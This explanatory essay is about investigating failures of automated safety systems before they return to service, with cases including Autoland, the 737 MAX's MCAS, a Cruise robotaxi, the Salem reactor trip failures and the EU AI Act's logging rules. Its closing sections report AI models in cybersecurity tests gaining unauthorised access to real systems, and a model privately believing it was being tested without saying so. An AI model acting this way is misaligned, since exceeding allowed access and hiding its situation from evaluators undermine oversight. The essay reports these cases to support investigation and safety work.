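The crew had less information and control than a monitoring pilot would want. While Autoland was on, they could transmit only on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz. A nearby pilot told AIN that he heard someone on that frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. AOPA found no human voice from the King Air in recordings of the tower frequency. The true explanation was therefore broadcast on the emergency frequency, while the controller heard the false one on the tower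 frequency. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026) points out that many controllers are not required, or even able, to listen to the emergency frequency.

Autoland also cannot abandon a landing and climb away for another attempt (a go-around). If a vehicle is blocking the runway, the aircraft will land anyway unless a pilot takes over. The Air Current found that the flight manual supplement does not mention this. Sources disagree on whether an aircraft under Autoland's control will follow a resolution advisory. IFATCA's paper says it can, while the Civil Aviation Authority says it will not and warns that the other aircraft's advisory may reverse as a result.

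The false message did little harm here because controllers would have cleared the airspace and runway for either emergency. Such a message would matter more if the pilots took over near the ground, since everyone around them would expect the aircraft to follow its announced path. The controller had several minutes but could not see cabin pressure or hear the crew. The crew could see that the message was wrong but had to cancel Autoland to correct it on the tower frequency.

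The simplest remedy is to broadcast what triggered the system, such as "Autoland active, cabin pressure lost, no pilot response," instead of a conclusion about the pilots. A button that changed the message to "crew conscious and monitoring" would help too, as would letting pilots choose the radio frequency without cancelling the landing. These changes would not make the landing more reliable. Straub said Garmin was learning from the event, but the company has not announced this particular change.

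The FAA opened an investigation and told The Air Current that the inquiry might lead to updated training and procedures. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that the NTSB was still deciding whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Neither agency appears to have published findings by early December 2026.

Garmin (2026) announced in October that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted one recorded real-world activation. That count leaves out a Cirrus jet near Austin, Texas, in September 2024. After an unidentified object struck the jet, Autoland came on twice for ten seconds each time, according to preliminary data cited by IFATCA, and the pilot landed it. The King Air emergency was the first that Autoland handled through to landing.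 One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent, so most of the evidence for the system's reliability still comes from Garmin's tests.

### The 737 MAX and one false reading

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose is very high, the engines produce extra lift that makes the control column feel lighter than certification rules allow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activated when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

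The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. It could push the nose down for about nine seconds, then again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. A faulty sensor led to the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, which killed all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Ethiopian investigators published this sequence for Flight 302 in their preliminary report.

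| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:38:44 | Just after take-off, the left sensor's reading begins to diverge from the right one's. It soon reaches 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor shows about 15. The captain's control column starts to shake, warning of a stall |
| 08:39:55 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 08:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds |
| 08:40:12 | The pilots use an electric switch to bring the nose partly back up |
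| 08:40:20 | MCAS pushes the nose down again |
| 08:40:35 | The first officer calls for the switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and the captain agrees |
| 08:41:54 | The first officer reports that moving the stabiliser by hand is not working |
| 08:43:11 | The recorder shows two brief electric nose-up inputs, which suggests that the crew have restored the power |
| 08:43:20 | MCAS pushes the nose down a last time. The aircraft hits the ground less than half a minute later |

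The first officer named the right switches, which cut power to the stabiliser, 35 seconds after MCAS first moved it. Boeing had reminded airlines of this remedy after the Lion Air crash. Cutting the power stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser pushing the nose down, and it could then be moved only with a hand wheel. The aircraft was accelerating with its engines still at take-off thrust, and at high speed the force of the air makes that wheel very hard to turn. When the Ethiopian investigators published their final report in 2022, the NTSB and its French counterpart objected that it paid too little attention to how the crew had managed speed and thrust.

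### Four seconds on paper

In Boeing's safety case, engineers followed FAA guidance and assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and begin to respond within about four seconds. They therefore rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". US rules forbid a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, but the lower rating allowed Boeing to rely on a single sensor, with the pilots in effect serving as the second check.

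Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that the assumptions about how pilots would respond were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. The NTSB identified a reason the same year: Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the broken sensor that triggered it. Unlike the test pilots, the accident crews also had a shaking control column and warnings that their speed and altitude readings disagreed, and they had to work out which of these mattered.

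Boeing also had a warning in its own records. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. On Flight 302, the pilots made their first nose-up correction 12 seconds after MCAS began to act.

The pilots had evidence that a sensor was wrong, since the stall warning shook only one control column and the two sides' instruments disagreed. But to recognise this, they had to compare instruments across the cockpit while struggling to hold the nose up. Every 737 MAX should have had a working alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which most of the fleet lacked. Even a working alert would have shown the crew only that the angle-of-attack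 measurement was faulty, not that this measurement was also moving the stabiliser.

The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they used switches to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely in Jakarta without understanding the cause. Their entry in the maintenance log left out both the shaking control column and their use of the switches. The fault was still there when another crew took off the next morning.

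### What a second sensor can and cannot do

Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, MCAS does not act. On Flight 302 they differed by nearly 60 degrees, so this check would have prevented every MCAS nose-down command without anyone having to diagnose the fault. Boeing also limited MCAS to one nose-down command each time the angle of attack rises, and limited its force so that pilots can overcome it with the control column.

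When two sensors disagree, comparing them doesn't reveal which is right. Disabling MCAS is still an acceptable response, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Suppose each sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours. A function that acts on one sensor can go wrong that often. If it needs both to agree, and they fail independently, the chance that both are faulty in a given hour is one in 10 billion. But the function is also unavailable about twice as often, because either sensor can disable it. That tradeoff would be unacceptable for a reactor's emergency cooling, since failing to start it may be worse than starting it needlessly.

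Sensors can also fail together. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar positions after take-off from Bilbao, Spain. The flight computers used the readings from the two that agreed, and a programmed protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off. Comparing sensor readings with a different kind of measurement, such as airspeed and weight, can catch a fault that two identical sensors share.

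Two neural networks trained on the same simulator runs may make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between one network and an independent physical measurement.

### A robotaxi that moved with a person underneath

Late in the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing an intersection in San Francisco. A human-driven car in the next lane hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The human driver did not stop. The robotaxi braked but hit her at about 19 miles an hour, and she ended up underneath it.

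The car stopped, then began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had detected a collision but classified it as an impact to the side of the car. For that kind of collision, the car was programmed to leave the traffic lane, which engineers regarded as a minimal risk condition. The car made its final stop because the software treated one wheel turning at a different speed from the others as a vehicle fault, not because it had detected a person.

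The software tracked the woman as a pedestrian before the collision but lost reliable track of her afterwards. A camera on the car's left side still showed her feet and lower legs, but the software did not classify them as a person. Robotaxis typically use learned systems for this kind of recognition. Because the software recognised no pedestrian, it treated the path as clear, although she had been directly in front of the car moments earlier and nothing had shown her leaving.

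A human driver could have drawn the right conclusion without seeing under the car. Exponent judged that an attentive driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A remote supervisor had almost no chance to intervene. If the car sped up and slowed down steadily, it covered the 20 feet in about three and a half seconds, too little time to open a video feed, understand the scene and send a command.

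The best time for a check is therefore just before the car moves. After a collision, the software could refuse to move the car if a person was near it at impact and no sensor has since located that person at a safe distance. The car would instead stay still, switch on its hazard lights and ask for help. This rule does not depend on classifying the collision correctly, and it would keep the car still if the sensors lost track of the person.

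Waiting is risky because another vehicle may hit a stationary car. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious collision during a one-minute wait is one in 1,000, and that such a collision would be as bad as dragging a person. Pulling over at once is then justified only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below one in 1,000. That chance is far higher after the car hits a pedestrian, but if it hits a traffic cone on a motorway, pulling over at once could be the safer choice.

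In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles' collision-detection software, which, according to the recall notice, could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was. Cruise estimated that, without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing is unlikely to reveal an error that rare, so developers have to simulate the scenario, including what happens after the first impact.

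### Robotaxis in a power cut

Stopping can also be the wrong choice. On 20 December 2025, the day of the King Air's landing, a fire at an electrical substation helped cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Robotaxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes, some for long periods, and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

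Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed. During the power cut, so many cars asked at once that the answers came late. The company said its cars still passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

When one car cannot interpret a situation, stopping to ask for confirmation is sensible. The trouble arose because a single cause affected many cars at once. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If cars normally send ten requests a minute, there is hardly any wait. If a power cut raises that to 60, then after ten minutes 400 requests are waiting, and the next car to ask will stand still for 20 minutes.

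The stopped cars were a hazard to other people, including those waiting for an ambulance stuck behind a blocked intersection. The San Francisco Fire Department had already complained in 2023 about dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of its crews. An engineer looking only at one car's record might still call its stop a success, because the stopped car was unlikely to hit anything.

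People on the street could see within seconds that the lights were out in every direction. Waymo's operations staff could have recognised the same pattern from a map of cars stopping within minutes of each other. Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks at intersections where drivers are already confused. The software still needs to recheck for pedestrians and cross traffic just before each car moves, because information about a power cut does not show whether the crossing is clear.

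## What must be understood before normal operation resumes?

On 22 February 1983, a reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey did not shut down when its protection system sent the signal. Operators shut it down by hand, but nobody noticed that the automatic shutdown had failed, and the plant started up again. Three days later, the same equipment failed in the same way.

### Two failed trips at Salem

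Salem's control rods hung above the core as long as electricity reached the mechanisms that held them. The current passed through two circuit breakers in a row, so opening either one would drop the rods. The automatic signal released a latch on each breaker. The manual switch released the same latch and also powered a separate coil that could open the breaker by itself.

On the 22nd, the reactor was at 20 per cent power when part of its electrical supply failed, setting off many alarms and disabling some instruments. The operators took 20 to 30 seconds to assess the plant, according to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983). When the supervisor ordered a manual trip, an operator pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back. The automatic signal arrived at almost the same moment, but both latches stuck. A later risk analysis, the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, puts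 the successful manual trip about three seconds after the automatic signal.

A working breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so the plant computer's printout of events would have shown the failure as a gap of about three seconds between the signal and the breakers opening. The company reviewed the shutdown but concentrated on why the operators had tripped the reactor by hand. It had no formal procedure for such reviews, and its operating staff were not used to interpreting the times on the printout.

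On the 25th, at 12 per cent power, the water level in a steam generator fell and the protection system again sent a trip signal. Both latches stuck, and the operators tripped the reactor about 25 seconds later. They took about half an hour to recognise that the automatic system had failed. The next day, after questions from NRC inspectors, the company reread the printout from the 22nd and discovered the first failure.

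The risk analysis estimates that each event had a 2.3 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core. It assumes that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten, and that the remaining protection would then fail about 2.3 per cent of the time. The true risk may have been lower, because the model did not account for the low power on the 25th. Even so, a careful reading of one printout would have prevented the second event. The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine until then (Lochbaum, 2012, *Fission Stories #106*).

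### What "fully understood" means in practice

On 8 July 1983, the NRC sent every US reactor owner *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, usually called Generic Letter 83-28. The letter called for programmes to ensure that the causes of unplanned shutdowns, and the response of safety equipment, are "fully understood prior to plant restart". According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, plants also had to be able to record, recall and display the data needed for that diagnosis.

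The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* lists what a post-trip review should establish before restart:

- the root cause and the sequence of events;
- that staff have taken near-term action to correct the cause;
- that the major safety systems responded within their specified limits;
- that the event has not exposed a new safety concern, such as a fault that occurs much more often than expected.

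A manager who holds or has held a senior operator's licence should lead the review, together with a shift technical advisor or a suitably trained engineer. Both must agree to recommend a restart. If either refuses, or if the event fails any of the four tests, a separate committee must assess the event. The plant must also preserve the physical evidence the committee would need.

Under Salem's new procedure, the operations manager could authorise a restart only if the cause was clear and all the equipment had worked as designed. If not, the plant could still restart, but it first had to investigate and take the results to its safety committee, and the general manager made the decision.

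This procedure would probably have stopped the restart after the first failure. The reason for the manual trip was clear enough, but a check of the equipment would have found the faulty breakers. A reactor coolant pump had also stopped for no apparent reason, which alone would have sent the event to the committee.

However, records can be misleading. Tests at Salem showed that a signal lasting less than a hundredth of a second could make the alarm panel and printout show a trip without fully activating the protection system. A reviewer had to know how the equipment behaved to distinguish a harmless brief signal from a stuck breaker. The NRC judged the operating staff's training insufficient for this, so an instrument specialist had to read every printout before a restart.

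Investigators also did not identify one definite cause of the sticking latches. They mainly suspected wear, along with dirt, poor lubrication and corrosion. Soon after the second failure, workers lubricated all but one of the failed devices, and nobody could reproduce the fault anymore. The remaining device was damaged before anyone could inspect it.

NRC staff nevertheless concluded that the underlying causes had been identified and resolved. The company fitted new latches, which had to work 25 times at the manufacturer and ten more times after installation. Passing all 35 trials is limited evidence of reliability, because a latch that fails 8 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing so if each trial is independent. The company also agreed to test the latch over 1,000 operations, which could reveal much rarer failures and the effects of wear.

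Generic Letter 83-28 also required plants of this type to connect the automatic signal to the breakers' separate coil. That connection would have tripped Salem's reactor on both days, whatever had made the latches stick. A remedy that works for every suspected cause can justify a restart even if investigators never learn which one was responsible.

### Recorders, reports and a grounded fleet

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data, such as speed and control positions, and another for cockpit sound. The data recorder keeps at least 25 hours, but many older voice recorders keep only two. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, nobody disconnected the voice recorder in time, so it recorded over the event.

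European law also requires reports, generally within 72 hours, of many events that cause no damage, including resolution advisories. After an accident, ICAO's rules call for an independent authority to investigate in order to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. An airline, by contrast, can have a commercial interest in a quick explanation.

Air accident investigations often take a year or more, and other aircraft of the same type usually keep flying in the meantime. Keeping them in service is harder to justify if they may all have the same fault. Every 737 MAX had the same MCAS software, which could push the nose down because of one false sensor reading.

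After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying with additional instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the design, if uncorrected, could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of roughly 45 years, or about one every three years. A second crash came less than five months after the first.

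China grounded its aircraft the next day, 11 March 2019. The United States followed on 13 March, after satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities between the two flights. The FAA lifted its order 20 months later, in November 2020, and EASA approved the aircraft's return in January 2021. The FAA's conditions included new software, a working alert for when sensors disagree, wiring changes, simulator training for pilots, and a test flight for each aircraft.

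Ethiopia did not publish its final report on the second crash until December 2022. Investigators still disagreed about why the sensor had failed. The Ethiopians blamed an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit it. Regulators did not need to settle this before the aircraft flew again. They knew how a false reading had led to a dive, and the redesigned software no longer let a single sensor cause one.

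### What should a learned system record?

A review of a learned system starts with the same questions as a post-trip review, but needs some additional records.

| Record | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Inputs exactly as the model received them | Earlier software may have filtered, delayed or lost a sensor reading |
| Outputs, and the commands the equipment received | A separate safety limit may have changed or blocked the model's command |
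| Model version, settings and surrounding software | An update may have replaced the model since the event |
| Memory from earlier moments, and any random numbers used | The same readings can otherwise produce a different action |
| What people saw and did, with times | The cause may be a misread display or a late response |

The Cruise collision illustrates the first row. An investigator would have needed the camera images to know that the injured woman was visible, and the list of detected objects to know that the software had failed to recognise her.

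With these records, engineers can try to replay the decision. In simplified form, the action at time $t$ is

$$a_t = f_\theta(x_t, m_t, r_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that make up the trained model, $x_t$ for the inputs, $m_t$ for the memory and $r_t$ for the random numbers. The same four ingredients should produce the same action, but computers round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can matter. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice would leave 1,000, while adding 4 and 4 first would give 1,010. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they can change the outcome when two actions have nearly equal scores. Exact replay may therefore require the original hardware and software settings.

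A simple system can easily store all its readings. The accident classifier described earlier receives 50 readings a second. At four bytes each, these take up about 17 megabytes a day, or roughly 3 gigabytes in six months. A car with many cameras produces far more data, so its designers may have to save the full data only around unusual events and depend on the software to recognise which events are unusual.

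Replay also lets engineers change one input at a time. If replacing a high radiation reading with a normal one stops the classifier from reporting a ruptured tube, its answer depended on that reading. With a controller, engineers can use this method only up to the first changed action, because a different valve position would have changed the plant's later readings. They would need a simulator for the rest of the replay.

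### Reproducing a decision and explaining it

A perfect replay shows what one version of the model does in one situation. Before restarting, people also need to know which other situations would produce the same mistake. For programmed automation, an engineer can often find out by reading the rule. For a learned system, engineers can replay thousands of variations to map where it fails, or examine its internal workings to find out why it made the mistake.

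*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods for explaining AI systems, including feature attribution, can produce convincing explanations of networks whose parameters are random. Such a network has learned nothing, so the explanations can't reflect anything it learned. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. An accident investigator could apply the same explanation method to an untrained copy of the system and distrust the method if the results looked equally convincing.

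Newer methods translate a language model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If $h$ is the original list, $V$ the first model and $R$ the second, training tries to make the reconstruction error small:

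$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The numbers would be hard to reconstruct from a description that lost most of their information, but the formula does not directly reward a description for being true or readable. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they used other methods to check the ones they relied on. In an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Such a method can give an investigator a lead missing from the system's own written explanation, but the lead still needs independent confirmation.

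No one has yet been able to give a full account of how a model works. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks, partly because this had proven difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigating why models misbehaved. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

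Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons, the basic computing units of a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, an investigator would still have to work out how thousands of understandable neurons combined to produce one bad decision.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that examining neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. They also tested methods for making language models forget hazardous knowledge, most of which appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, an emergency controller retrained after an accident might pass a replay of that accident but still have the fault in other conditions. None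 of these studies examined a system for handling physical emergencies, so they give only a rough idea of what an investigator could learn about one.

### Searching the records after a failure

Anthropic's review of four incidents in 2026 shows that a search of an AI system's records can miss something important. During cybersecurity tests, its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

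The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan selected. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

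As at Salem, a later inquiry uncovered an earlier failure from evidence already on file. The wider search is more reassuring than the first, though an AI reviewer could miss the same problems as the models it reviews.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Correcting the connection would block this route to the internet even if no one knew why the models acted as they did, but the uncorrected behaviour could reappear in another setting. The company also planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Unlike a national accident investigator, which has legal powers to obtain evidence, a voluntary reviewer depends on what the company agrees to share.

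### Logging and reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not require enough detail to replay events exactly. Six months may also be too short, since a log from January could be deleted before someone looks for it in August.

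Providers must report a serious incident to the authorities once they establish a link between the incident and the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline depends on the harm and is counted from when they become aware of the incident.

| Type of incident | Latest time for a report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
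| Most other serious incidents | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A similar rule at Salem might have stopped workers from lubricating the failed latches before anyone had examined them properly.

The logging duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems in listed uses, such as safety components in electricity supply, and in August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The reporting duty, which is in a different chapter, kept its start date of August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems were also postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before the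 later dates. Aircraft and road vehicles remain largely under their own safety laws.

### The cost of staying shut down

A 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1.2 million in electricity sales each day it is shut down, if power sells for $50 a megawatt-hour. Suppose core damage would cost $10 billion. Another day of investigation is then worth its cost if it lowers the probability of core damage by more than about one in 8,000.

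By the same figures, a failed trip like those at Salem has an expected cost of $23 million, equal to 19 days of lost output. Reading the printout would have delayed the restart by perhaps an hour. Long investigations are harder to justify, because each extra week tends to reveal less than the last but costs just as much in lost output.

Staying shut down can also be dangerous. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan gradually closed all its reactors and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that people used less heating as a result, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those caused by the accident. Closing one reactor on a grid with spare capacity would have a much smaller effect. Grounding the 737 MAX cost Boeing and its customers billions of dollars, but most passengers could take other aircraft.

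If only an AI adviser is in doubt, a plant can often restart without it. Deciding whether to switch off a last-resort system is harder. Suppose an unexplained fault made Garmin's Autoland fail in one landing out of 50. It would still be far better than nothing if the only pilot was unconscious, so it would be sensible to keep it available for that emergency, warn pilots who can still fly not to use it, and continue the investigation.

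If the cause is still unknown, operators can also restart under restrictions, such as lower power, closer monitoring or an earlier version of the software. Each restriction has to address the suspected fault. An earlier version of a model helps only if an update introduced the fault, and low power did not make Salem's latches less likely to stick. A learned controller that had given an unexplained valve command could return to service with programmed limits on its commands, if every command within those limits was safe. If engineers could not establish such limits, the plant could run on its conventional controller while they kept looking for the cause.
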